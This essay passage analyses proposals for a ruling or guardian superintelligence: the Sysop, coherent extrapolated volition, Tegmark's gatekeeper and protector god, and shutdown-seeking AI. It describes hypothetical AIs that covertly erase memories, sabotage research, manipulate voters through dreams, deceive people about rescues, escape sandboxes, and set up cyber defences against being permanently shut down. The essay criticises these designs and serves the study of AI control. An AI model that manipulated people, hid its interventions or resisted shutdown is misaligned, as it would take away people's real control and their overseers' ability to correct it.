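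If the same odds apply to the Sysop, there is a 1 in 52 chance that it is the aggressor, and then nobody could resist it. But if any single aggressor could destroy everyone, having 100 superintelligences is far more dangerous than having one. Having several helps only if the failure of one leaves the others intact.

The argument is weaker if peaceful superintelligences can unite against an aggressor. Sandberg (2001), in *Sysops and enlightened despots*, suggested that a diverse society would suffer disasters but keep developing countermeasures. He thought it dangerous to present the Sysop as the only realistic alternative to global death, because people would then stop looking for others. His alternative has no single controller, but he admitted it would be messy and hard to analyse. A firm alliance could reduce the mess by inspecting every new superintelligence and stopping the dangerous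 ones, but it would then perform most of the Sysop's functions.

### The sealed community

If defenders have the advantage, no polis can break into another. A ruling class could then create trillions of minds inside its polis and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky considered this an even worse moral problem than war. A Sysop could prevent this torture because it would already control the matter that the rulers' computers and walls were made of.

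A peace treaty would not help these victims, since their rulers needn't threaten any other polis. Letting people move between polises wouldn't help either, because the rulers could prevent the minds they had created from leaving or even learning that other polises exist. The sealed community is therefore the stronger reason for having an enforcer underneath everything, and it is also why the Sysop can't leave anyone a completely private space.

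In *Reproductive Cloning*, a later exchange, Yudkowsky argued that "ontological location is irrelevant to morality". He was replying to a view he attributed to Lee Corbin, that outsiders had no right to regulate simulations on privately owned computers. A mind keeps its claims when it runs on somebody else's machine, and rulers who create a mind don't own it any more than parents own their children. If Yudkowsky is right, property rights can't protect the sealed polis from outside regulation, because its victims are people and not anyone's property.

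### What the rule requires

The rule that nobody may use matter against another person without consent is much easier to state than to apply. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to critics, which Fehlinger (2001) quoted in the *Sysop vs. Liberty* discussion, was to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop wouldn't let them do. Several replies exposed questions that the rule leaves open.

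**Monitoring.** The Sysop would have to watch all the matter that anyone might use as a weapon and every computer that might contain a mind. Yudkowsky wrote that "totally transparent omnipresence doesn't look very complicated to me". Sandberg thought it would be enormously complicated, because the Sysop would need to process about as much information as the rest of society and to grow whenever any other system became more complex. Society would then have to either limit its growth or spend most of its resources watching itself.

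This objection is stronger for some of the Sysop's tasks than for others. An ordinary operating system can stop one program from overwriting another without understanding what either is for. The Sysop could perhaps block a laser beam in the same way. But it would have to interpret a private computation to tell whether a person was suffering inside it, so protecting people in sealed communities would require much more intrusive monitoring than preventing ordinary violence.

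Sandberg also argued that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could determine whether they are dangerous. The Sysop would then have to confine people to technologies it knew to be safe or accept some risk. Someone replied in the same discussion that if the Sysop ran into something it couldn't handle, it would warn everyone it could. That is sensible, but it amounts to admitting that the Sysop couldn't guarantee safety.

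**Harm.** *A free Utopia*, a proposal from an online forum, has only four laws. People may not physically harm others or damage their property without permission, restrict their freedom, or plot to do any of these things. The author hoped that better phrasing would close the loopholes, but the difficulty is in the concepts themselves. Someone who buys the last house in a village restricts where others can live, and someone who unknowingly spreads a disease harms people physically. The Sysop would need an answer for every such case, and a broader definition of harm would make it forbid more.

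Accidents raise a similar problem. Brian Atkins, who defended the Sysop on another mailing list, SL4, argued it would be worthwhile even if it could prevent only 10% of bad events. He said that when it couldn't keep someone safe, it would warn them of the danger and let them decide what to do. Bone (2001), in *Sysop yet again*, replied that warning people early enough would require detailed simulations of the world. He also thought "safe" was subjective, and feared that concern for security would override everything else. A Sysop that only blocked attacks would have a much smaller job than one that also protected people from earthquakes.

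**Consent.** Bradbury (2001) answered the standing challenge with a deliberately awkward case. He would manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would disassemble herself after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky (2001) replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." It looked evil to him, but he allowed that some version might be acceptable. The memory is false, so she never consented. But Bradbury could have designed her to agree sincerely as soon as she woke up. To rule that out, the Sysop would have to regulate what kinds of people anyone may create, as well as how they are treated afterwards.

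A comment on *The Elysium Proposal*, an essay about a related design, makes the same kind of objection. Under that proposal, nobody may torture the minds they create, and every created mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation. The commenter imagines a clever AI that wants to hurt a particular man. The AI could design a mind that was glad to exist and use it against him without breaking either rule. A superintelligence would find loopholes like this that a person might miss.

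The Sysop would need to know how much detail makes a simulated being a person. Corwin wanted to simulate some beings of roughly human intelligence to study a problem in game theory. Most would get hurt, and he would erase the survivors. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would feel if he learned that he was a character in somebody's simulation and therefore had no rights. Yudkowsky said Corwin must run the experiment in too little detail to produce a citizen. If the Sysop set the threshold for personhood too high, it would permit torture, and if too low, it would ban harmless games and research.

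The same threshold would also restrict the Sysop, since it might need to model people to predict their actions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) acknowledged that a ban on conscious simulations could make an AI's predictions less accurate. The ban could even bias the AI's predictions about what people would count as a conscious simulation.

**Children.** A toddler doesn't consent when her father pulls her out of the road. Block, Smith and Reel, who apply Murray Rothbard's libertarian theory to children, accept that caring for them involves some "aggression in the form of supervision and restraint". They treat parents as trustees whom a court can replace, rather than as owners. But people disagree about what a trustee may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes parents who take a child out of school or have a daughter's genitals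 cut to follow a cultural norm, while the state claims an interest in the child becoming a full citizen. The Sysop would fail the child by allowing both, but forbidding both would mean enforcing a view about education as well as a rule against violence.

**Contracts that bind oneself.** A gambler might ask the Sysop to ignore his later requests to bet. If it complied, his earlier wish would eventually override his current one. If it always followed his latest wishes, he couldn't protect himself from temptation, and no one could rely on a promise he wanted to break. Self-copying makes this harder, because a person could sign a contract and then create a thousand copies who remember signing it, and the Sysop would have to decide whether the copies had agreed to anything.

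Whoever answers these questions is making law, even if the original rule is short. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents that write, interpret and administer law to unsettle legal theories that base the legitimacy of institutions on their human origins. The Sysop would be an extreme case. People could accept its basic rule and still object that no human had chosen how the Sysop applied it to their children.

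### A means that the machine could drop

Yudkowsky listed several objections himself. Critics might hold that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that it is unsafe to depend on a single system. They might think it wrong to impose any one moral rule on everybody, including the Sysop's. Another objection is that the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops might outweigh the suffering in sealed communities.

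He treated all of these objections as factual claims about what would happen. The machine was to take on the role only if it predicted good results, so if the objections were correct, it would choose several independent civilizations instead. In the *Sysop vs. Liberty* discussion, Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop malfunctioned after ages of self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2001) made the same point in reply, saying that it would stop being a Sysop if the arrangement no longer served people. Fehlinger had also asked whether the inhabitants could dismiss it by unanimous vote, and Yudkowsky did not promise this in his reply.

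The reply works well against the objection about putting all our eggs in one basket, because that objection is about risk. It works less well against the objection that imposing one rule on everybody is wrong. Someone can believe this while admitting that the rule would have excellent results, so no forecast of those results will change their mind. The reply also can't reassure people who distrust the Sysop, because the Sysop itself would judge whether it deserved their trust.

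Yudkowsky gave up on the scenario on 6 December 2001 because of how people interpreted it, not because he had found a better argument against it. In *The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that a substantial minority insisted on seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote. He also denied that the scenario had anything to do with the institute where he worked. In another message that day, he called it a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence might do, useful for showing that the dangers had at least one possible solution.

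That message describes two versions that people might find less alarming. In Gordon Worley's "Unix" version, the controlling process at the bottom is not conscious. In the other, which Yudkowsky traces to Michael Anissimov, the first superintelligence adjusts the laws of physics. Either way, hurting someone without their consent would be impossible. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence's motives could be as reliable as a physical law, so the difference mattered only to human psychology.

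He was probably right that someone whose attack fails couldn't tell the three versions apart. But unlike a fixed law, a conscious or at least intelligent enforcer can decide a case its designers never considered. This helps in deciding whether a new kind of mind counts as a person, and it also means the answers could change. His comparison with physics assumes that the Sysop's motives stay the same, even though he wanted it to be able to abandon its role.

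People still associate the Sysop with Yudkowsky. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, contrasts the idea with his more recent calls for a global ban on superintelligence. Its author remembers hearing him propose the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001. But Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

### A "Nice Place to Live"

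By 2004, Yudkowsky no longer wanted the makers of a superintelligence to choose its rules. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the superintelligence first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. It could then replace itself with a different superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or whatever else humanity preferred.

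He also described one world that people might choose, called a "Nice Place to Live". It would have a small set of universal background rules, and the superintelligence would not optimize the details of individual lives. The rules would work like the behaviour of nature rather than legal regulations. Ageing, for example, is a background rule of the present world that he would gladly remove. People could learn all the rules in a reasonable time and plan around them, as in the world that *Free to Optimize* later proposed. He hoped the Nice Place to Live would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and did not expect it to last forever.

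This resembles the Sysop, but Yudkowsky deliberately left it out of the starting design because he thought the rules were guesses that added complexity and might be hard to remove once programmers had built them in. He had a similar objection to starting with a system that gives each individual control over their own affairs. A collective process can decide to give individuals such rights, but individuals who each control only themselves can't redesign the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers made about those rules would be permanent.

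He was also less sure about the rules themselves. He said he had once been a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but now suspected that removing all nonconsensual effects would destroy much of human nature. In his hardest example, a superintelligence that followed only an infant's own wishes might turn the child into a strange and very powerful infant, because the expectation that the child will become an ordinary adult comes from its parents and genes, not from its mind at six months.

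Yudkowsky admitted that the new proposal has a serious drawback. If most people turned out not to care about fairness, their improved wishes might lead to a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. This would repeat the problem of the sealed community, but with majority approval. Programmers could prevent it by writing in a bill of rights, but he thought this would amount to taking over the world, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He did expect humanity's improved wishes to produce their own bill of rights. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off.

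The Sysop protects the victims from the start but relies on the superintelligence to get the rules right. The later proposal lets humanity correct the rules, but it might leave the victims unprotected. Protecting minds from torture seems one of the safest rules to fix in advance, even though it would leave open which minds count, because even people who disagree about nearly everything else would seldom regret it.

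### Nozick's minimal state

Robert Nozick wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the source of the experience machine, mainly to defend a state limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. He argued that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People without a government would hire protection agencies, and one agency would come to dominate each territory. It would stop outsiders from using unreliable methods to punish its clients, and would compensate those outsiders by protecting them too.

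The Sysop has similar functions but a different justification. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which forbid violating one person's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Yudkowsky justified the Sysop by its results, so it would lose its authority if another arrangement worked better. The Sysop would also impose its protection before anyone had hired it. Nozick objected to keeping wealth equal because people upset any fixed pattern as soon as they trade freely. The Sysop would avoid that problem by dividing the Solar System only once, though a follower of Nozick could still ask what entitled it to do so.

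Nozick's last chapter describes a "framework for utopia", in which people can start whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. The framework is libertarian, but the communities needn't be. A monastery could forbid private property as long as the monks were free to leave. *A free Utopia* gives communities less power, since the most they could do to members who ignored local laws is expel them. "Sysop skins" are closer to Nozick's version, with a superintelligence enforcing the framework.

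Nozick encountered some of the same problems that the Sysop raises. He thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, an answer to the question of self-binding contracts that many would find appalling. He also saw that children need to learn about life outside their community, even though their parents may want to keep it from them. Without that knowledge, they could make little use of a right to leave.

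Ordinary states can leave many of these questions vague because they see very little of what people do. The police investigate complaints, and most quarrels and broken promises never reach a court. A Sysop that enforced the same laws on every atom would have to answer all of these questions. It could wait for complaints, as the police do, but minds in a sealed polis would have no way to complain.

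## Guardians that act only in emergencies

The Sysop has to decide whether each act, contract and private computation breaks its rules. A guardian that acted only in emergencies would leave most of those decisions to people. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes two superintelligences that come close to this. The gatekeeper ignores every disaster except the creation of a rival, while the protector god secretly helps wherever it can.

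### The gatekeeper

Tegmark introduces the gatekeeper as a way to preserve a society that humans run themselves. His example comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which people have abolished property and live on a guaranteed income while robots do nearly all the work. This society has no superintelligence, but technological progress would eventually produce one, and people might then lose control of their future. To prevent this, they could build a gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another while interfering as little as necessary.

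The gatekeeper would watch for such attempts with the least intrusive surveillance it could devise. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark suggests it could use nanotechnology to erase their progress from their brains as well as their computers.

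These methods cause little disruption, but they can take away a lot of control. Propaganda, for example, shapes what a whole population wants without interrupting anyone's day. Locking a laboratory would be more disruptive than erasing a memory, but the researchers would know what had happened and could argue about it. A gatekeeper that cared about agency would announce the ban and enforce it openly.

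The gatekeeper would also have to decide when research becomes an attempt to build a superintelligence. If it acted early, mild measures might be enough, but it would stop a lot of harmless work. Waiting until it was sure would disturb fewer people, though it might then have to take drastic measures against them. A goal of minimal interference doesn't specify which of these interferes less. In Conn's summary, the limit is fairly high, since robots with slightly subhuman intelligence are common and some people have merged with machines. But Tegmark points out that human minds running on computers might improve themselves until they became superintelligent. The gatekeeper would therefore have to limit how far people could enhance their own minds.

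Tegmark expects a controversy over whether to build the gatekeeper, so people would probably know about it at first. Some religious people might support it because they object to building anything more godlike. Critics might reply that if spreading life through the cosmos takes a superintelligence, the gatekeeper could trap humanity in the Solar System forever. Its sabotage could go unnoticed, so later generations might not know it exists and might conclude that superintelligence is impossible.

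Everything else would be up to people. Tegmark calls the gatekeeper "completely indifferent" to whatever else they do, so it wouldn't try to prevent great suffering or even human extinction. A benevolent superintelligence could follow the same policy out of restraint rather than indifference, but it would need a very good reason to let humanity die out.

### The protector god

Tegmark suggests that people who would accept a gatekeeper might prefer one that also looked after them. The protector god helps people secretly, and only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. If one had existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give them ideas for useful inventions in their sleep.

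Preventing a war is a response to an emergency, but sending people inventions is not. The protector god has a reason to act whenever it could make people happier, and it holds back mainly to avoid being noticed. For example, it could shrink one patient's tumour, but if it shrank every tumour, doctors would realize that something strange was happening. Which patients it saved would therefore depend partly on what doctors were likely to notice.

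Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers learn of German submarine attacks in advance but prevent only some of them, to avoid revealing that they have broken the code. The codebreakers had a stronger reason for secrecy than the protector god does. Their enemy could have changed the code, so staying hidden helped them save more people later. The protector god hides from the people it protects because it expects them to be happier if they feel in control.

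The protector god lets people make most of their own decisions, but they have much worse technology than it could give them. They get only what they can understand and reinvent, perhaps with a few hints. Tegmark adds that the protector god might slow human progress so that its own technology stays far enough ahead to keep it hidden. It might also have to hold back statistics, since people with good enough records could work out that disasters were happening less often than expected.

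### Feeling in control and being in control

A toddler with a toy steering wheel in the back seat may feel that he is driving. If he turns the wheel left just before his father turns left, the feeling gets stronger, but the car would have gone left anyway.

The protector god has to preserve only people's feeling of control. Suppose a town is about to vote for a dam that it expects people to regret. It could damage the site with a small earthquake, but then people would feel that nature had defeated them. If it instead sent persuasive dreams to a few undecided voters, the town would reject the dam and residents would believe they had decided for themselves. The protector god should prefer the dreams, even though they interfere with the judgement that the vote was meant to express. In general, it has a reason to intervene by changing people's thoughts, because people tend to experience the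 resulting wishes as their own.

A machine that aimed to preserve actual control couldn't send the dreams, because the result of the vote would no longer depend on what the voters would have wanted without them. Actual control also survives when people learn exactly how a decision was made, whereas the town's feeling of control would disappear if it found out about the dreams.

Tegmark acknowledges the difference between real and perceived freedom. Some religious scholars explain suffering by saying that God wants to leave people some freedom, but Tegmark writes that the protector god allows suffering because *perceived* freedom makes people happier overall. This is acceptable if happiness is all that matters, but it doesn't give people who want to steer their own lives any more than the appearance of doing so.

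It is hard to tell how many people would accept the imitation. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presented answers from the first 14,866 people to take a survey that accompanied the book. The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The sample was self-selected, since anyone could take part through a link on the Future of Life Institute's website, and people who do that are probably unusually interested in AI. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply, and adding more volunteers wouldn't make the sample more typical.

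The survey's page also directed people to Conn's short summaries of the scenarios, which don't mention that the gatekeeper might erase memories or that the protector god lets some preventable suffering happen. People who relied on these summaries may have been choosing more attractive machines than the ones in the book. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the 2,000 American adults in a national survey wanted strong regulation of AI development. That is better evidence about public opinion, but someone who wants strict regulation now might still welcome a protector god that was known to be safe.

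### Machines that might return for an asteroid

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested a guardian with a much higher threshold for intervening. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he described machines whose only purpose is to bring about the future people want, but which are never completely sure what that is. The interviewer worried that such a machine would make life too comfortable, and Russell agreed that removing all failure and disease could make life pointless.

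He then considered what would happen if people couldn't flourish alongside superintelligent machines, however well designed. In that case, he said on The Diary Of A CEO, the machines would disappear, because that would be best for us. They might stay available for "real existential emergencies", such as a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth. He hoped instead for a "happy medium" in which people could use the machines to build a much better civilization.

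Russell compared the machines to parents who step back and tell their children to tie their own shoelaces. He had used the same example in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, where he said that a properly designed machine would intervene only to the extent that human autonomy is preserved. He admitted on the later podcast that the comparison isn't perfect. Parents who have stopped tying shoelaces will still take a child with a broken leg to hospital, so the comparison seems to support a guardian that helps with much smaller emergencies than extinction.

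Even extinction is hard to use as a threshold, because the machines would have to act before they knew whether it would happen. Small risks also add up, as they do when new superintelligences keep appearing. If the machines ignored every threat with no more than a 1% chance of killing everyone, people could create so many of these threats that one would probably kill everyone. The machines could limit the total risk instead, but then they could end up rationing risk among countries rather than acting only in rare emergencies. Whether they allowed one country's experiment would depend on what every other country was doing.

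### When the guardian never has to act

A guardian might go for centuries without intervening, and people would seem to have been in control the whole time. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar situation in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). Black wants Jones to do something, but would rather not get involved. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

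Frankfurt used the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so it seems wrong to excuse Jones because of Black.

A guardian can take away people's agency over an outcome without ever acting. Suppose that a government considered a nuclear attack and decided that it would be wrong, while a guardian stood ready to disable the missiles. The ministers were responsible for their choice and deserve as much credit for it as they would have without the guardian. But they had no power over whether the target cities survived, because the guardian would have stopped an attack.

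It matters when the guardian would step in. Black would act before Jones decided, so Jones can't even choose otherwise. A guardian that disabled missiles in flight would let the ministers order an attack and take the blame for it. The gatekeeper is more like Black when it spreads ideas to keep people from wanting a superintelligence.

The philosophers David Widerker and Robert Kane objected that Black needs some sign of what Jones is going to decide. If the sign is completely reliable, something had already settled Jones's decision, and if it isn't, Jones could still decide otherwise. A guardian that waits for people to act doesn't need to predict their decisions. This is an advantage when waiting is safe, but it may not be safe to wait for someone to build a rival superintelligence, which might be impossible to stop once it exists.

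How much agency people lose also depends on what the guardian prevents. Nobody chooses to be hit by an asteroid, so deflecting one doesn't override anyone's decision, though it does take away people's chance to deflect it themselves. Few people would miss the power to start a nuclear war, but a small country may rely on the threat of one to deter a larger neighbour. If everyone knew that the guardian would stop the missiles, the threat would no longer work. Preventing one terrible outcome could therefore change many decisions made when that outcome is far from happening.

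### The dilemma of rescue

People who know that a guardian will rescue them may take more risks and make less effort. Suppose an experiment is worth 1 unit to the people running it, but has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in which they would lose 100 units. Their expected loss is 2 units, which is more than the experiment is worth, so they decide against it. If a guardian prevents nine out of ten such disasters, the expected loss falls to 0.2 and the experiment looks worthwhile. People then run it, and on average one run in 500 ends in disaster, whereas there were no such disasters before the guardian came because nobody ran the experiment.

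The guardian could threaten not to help reckless people, but they might not believe it. A helper who would always rather help than stand by can't easily get others to look after themselves, because they know the helper will give in. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A superintelligence that everyone knows to be benevolent would face an extreme form of it.

If the guardian never failed, recklessness about the disasters it prevents would do harm only through smaller disasters that it allows. Leaders who knew that no war could turn nuclear might start conventional wars more readily, and people would die in them without the guardian intervening. Announcing an exact threshold could encourage more risk-taking. If the guardian repaired a failing dam only when at least 10,000 people were in danger, a town of 9,000 below the dam would have a reason to attract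 more residents. The guardian could reduce these incentives by leaving people with part of the cost, as insurers do. For example, it might save everyone from the flood but not rebuild their houses.

A guardian could stay secret so that people don't count on its help, but it would then have to invent an ordinary explanation for each rescue and mislead anyone who investigated. People also couldn't check whether it was keeping to its threshold for intervening, or ask it to stop.

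Secrecy might not prevent recklessness either. People judge risks partly by how often things go wrong. If a hidden guardian prevented nine out of ten disasters, an experiment with a 2% risk of disaster would appear to have a 0.2% risk, and that low risk would lead people to run it, just as it would if they knew about the guardian. A country that survived several nuclear near misses because of secret interventions might conclude that its safeguards were excellent.

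A compromise would be to tell people that the guardian exists but not exactly when it will act, much as the public knows about undercover police without knowing where they are. The guardian could then report each rescue afterwards, so that people learned how much danger they had been in. Some people would still take advantage of it, but others could see this happening and pass laws against it, which they couldn't do if the guardian's existence were hidden from them.

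## Superintelligence that acts once and then withdraws

A guardian that stays can influence people's behavior for centuries without ever acting, because it might act. A superintelligence that did one job and then left for good wouldn't have this effect, since whatever people did afterwards would succeed or fail without it.

A superintelligence that acts once and then withdraws needs a task it can finish, a way to tell that it has finished, somebody to take over whatever still needs running, and a way to stop. Most research on these requirements was meant to make AI easier to control, rather than to protect people's agency. It is still relevant here because a machine has to be able to stop before it can withdraw.

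### A task with an end

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes genies from sovereigns. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in the world and may pursue long-range objectives. The Sysop is a sovereign, but a machine that acts once and withdraws resembles a genie given a single command.

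*Task-directed AGI*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, adds a condition on the commands. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine capable of a wide range of intellectual work.) Each command must be achievable with limited effort, and extra effort must not keep making the result count as better. "Cure everyone who has malaria today" might meet this condition, but "Keep everyone healthy" would not, because there will always be someone else to keep healthy.

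A goal that has an end is surprisingly hard to write. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it pours in water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one small place, has a deadline, and has a maximum score of 1. But if the broomstick maximizes its expected score, it maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full enough. That probability never quite reaches 100%, because the broomstick's camera or memory might be faulty, so the broomstick will fetch another bucket even if doing so raises the probability only from 99.9% to 99.91%.

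The article's remedy is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The broomstick could then fill the cauldron and stop. But flooding the workshop would also pass this test, and the rule doesn't prevent the broomstick from doing something terrible after 1 p.m. The machine's components need limits too, because a subroutine designed to save as much memory as possible might keep working after the main task was over.

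An AI that wants exactly a thousand paperclips gains nothing from making more, but it might count them again and again to make sure. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this endless checking and hedging "entrenchment". They think a deadline may help, unless the AI is unsure what time it is.

A benevolent superintelligence would face the same difficulty. After curing a disease, it could always stay a little longer in case the disease came back. Few people would be happy with a 95% chance that humanity is safe, but the superintelligence would have to accept some chance that its work would fail in order to leave at all.

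A limited task does not guarantee a weak machine either. Yudkowsky argued in *Limited AGI* (2017) that limited tasks may need only limited powers, but he warned that more power is useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to counter the tendency to acquire it throughout the system. The task itself might also require great power. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his view that preventing anyone else from creating a dangerous AI takes a lot of power, and that any machine able to do it would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe. Such a superintelligence would probably be strong enough to stay after completing its task.

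### The handover

Some of what the machine started may need to continue after it withdraws. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the proposal to follow humanity's improved wishes, covers this most fully. Yudkowsky called the proposal an "initial dynamic", a process that runs first and selects what runs next. Its purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". If people, going by their improved wishes, would not want such a machine, it would shut itself down in an orderly way.

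He didn't want the starting process to take steps that people could not reverse. For example, he had considered making it seek compromises between people's wishes. But if the starting rules required compromise about everything, people who wanted to abolish that requirement would have to compromise over how to do it.

He also expected people to take over gradually. Their votes would carry some weight from the start, but the machine could overrule a decision they would predictably regret. As they became wiser, their decisions would match their improved wishes more closely, until a direct vote could settle a question. The machine would control the timetable, because its forecasts would determine how much a vote counted. A population that felt ready to govern itself couldn't bring the handover forward just by voting for it. The proposal therefore allows the superintelligence to withdraw but doesn't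 guarantee that it will.

### Endings and the possibility of return

How much a withdrawal changes depends on whether the machine could come back, and on who would decide.

| Ending | Could the machine return? | Who would decide? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary shutdown | Yes | Whoever set the conditions for restarting it | The machine has a reason to protect itself while it is off |
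| Shutdown with a stored copy | Yes | Whoever controls the copy | People may fight over the copy |
| Deletion of every copy | No, though people could build another | Nobody | It can't help in a later catastrophe |
| Departure into space | Yes | The machine | It is still a guardian, only farther away |
| Replacement by a new system | Only if the new system allows it | The new system | People may have exchanged one ruler for another |

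Even a temporary shutdown carries risks. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI expecting to wake up might first set up cyber defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was shut down. It would have even more reason to do this if it had other goals to pursue later. An AI that wanted to shut down permanently would have less reason to protect itself.

### Machines that want to be switched off

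Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI had done some useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that couldn't hack would have to earn access to the button. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new skill to hurt anyone.

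The goal of shutting down has an unusually clear end. An AI that has shut down can't entrench itself, because it no longer does anything. An AI is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down. Descartes argued that anyone who is thinking can be certain they exist, and by the same reasoning an AI that is still thinking can be certain it hasn't shut down.

But such an AI isn't benevolent, because it helps people only to reach the button. Goldstein and Robinson call their approach "beneficial goal misalignment". A superintelligence could probably also reach the button without doing the work. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI may shut down immediately, and they count this as a safety feature. But if an AI built to improve the world once and then leave did this, the improvement would never happen.

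Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the AI a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't shut itself down. The AI would run inside two sandboxes, barriers that separate a program from the rest of the world. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible, while the inner one would be weak enough that any AI with dangerous abilities could break out and press a button to switch itself off.

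He sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI, but it needs strong assumptions. Any AI with a dangerous ability must also be able to escape the inner sandbox easily, and people must test an AI capable of escaping before they build a dangerous one. The AI that can escape must press the button at once, and people must then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer worries that they would instead strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on.

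A benevolent machine that acts once would need its goals in the opposite order, with the task first and the shutdown second. Some of Conitzer's warnings also apply to it. An AI with a strong tendency to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown and make major changes to the world to finish its other work as well as possible. It might also create other powerful AIs to make sure that it shut down. The task would therefore have to require that the machine leave no other machines behind and make no last-minute changes.

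### A shutdown clause that worked too late

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* is about a superintelligence that transforms the world and then disappears almost immediately. Its maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions to follow. The superintelligence concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates new partners for both. It also reverses ageing and puts guards in the air to prevent lethal violence.

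One of the precautions makes the machine die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. About 89.8% of people have already asked by the time Stephen Grass, who has just lost his wife and daughter in the move, makes his own request, and the machine vanishes moments later.

The clause removes the machine but leaves everything it has done. The machine tells Stephen that the changes will stay and that he won't be able to travel to his wife for decades. It can already predict every argument he will make, and it knows that people would have wanted a different program, but the clause counts only requests that people have actually made. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was meant to avoid this mistake. Yudkowsky wrote there that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

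The machine would have less need to forecast if it had to be able to undo its work. It could make a change, let people live with it for some years, reverse it if they asked, and only then leave. That would have given Stephen at least a chance to save his marriage. But the requirement would rule out irreversible changes, which might include some of the most valuable ones. The threshold matters too, because the machine would have stayed if only 89% of people had objected.

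### The next superintelligence

The knowledge and hardware that produced the superintelligence remain after it withdraws. Suppose that in each later year there is a 0.1% chance that someone builds another, perhaps one that isn't benevolent. The chance that nobody does so for *n* years is 0.999^*n*, which is about 90% for a century, 37% for a thousand years, and 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand years.

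A single act could delay AI development. *Pivotal act*, a wiki page, gives the example of building self-replicating machines in the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. But people would still know how to make GPUs, and eventually somebody would start again. To stop them permanently, the superintelligence would have to leave behind a gatekeeper that kept destroying the chips, and people would then live under its rule. If the gatekeeper was much simpler than the superintelligence, it might be a worse ruler. For example, it might destroy a new kind of computer because it couldn't tell that the computer was harmless, and nobody would be left who could correct it.

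The superintelligence could instead leave defences, such as secure software and better vaccines, that make people harder to attack without forbidding them to do anything. A device that decides which research is dangerous would govern people, even if its makers called it a defence. However, nobody knows whether any defence would hold against a hostile superintelligence. The same uncertainty led Yudkowsky to argue for the Sysop.

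The superintelligence might instead strengthen human institutions before withdrawing, staying until countries could reliably inspect computer factories and large AI projects themselves. People would still live under a ban, but they would enforce it and could change it. Their system wouldn't have to be perfect if it kept improving. If the yearly risk of someone building another superintelligence started at 0.1% and each year was 1% lower than the year before, the chance that nobody ever built one would be about 90%. If the risk stopped falling at 0.01%, the chance of getting through the next ten thousand years without one would be at most 37%.

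I would be unreasonable to expect any institution to improve steadily for that long.

More realistically, the machine's departure would trade some long-term safety for human control, and the question is how much of that safety its preparations could preserve.

### One act that settles the future

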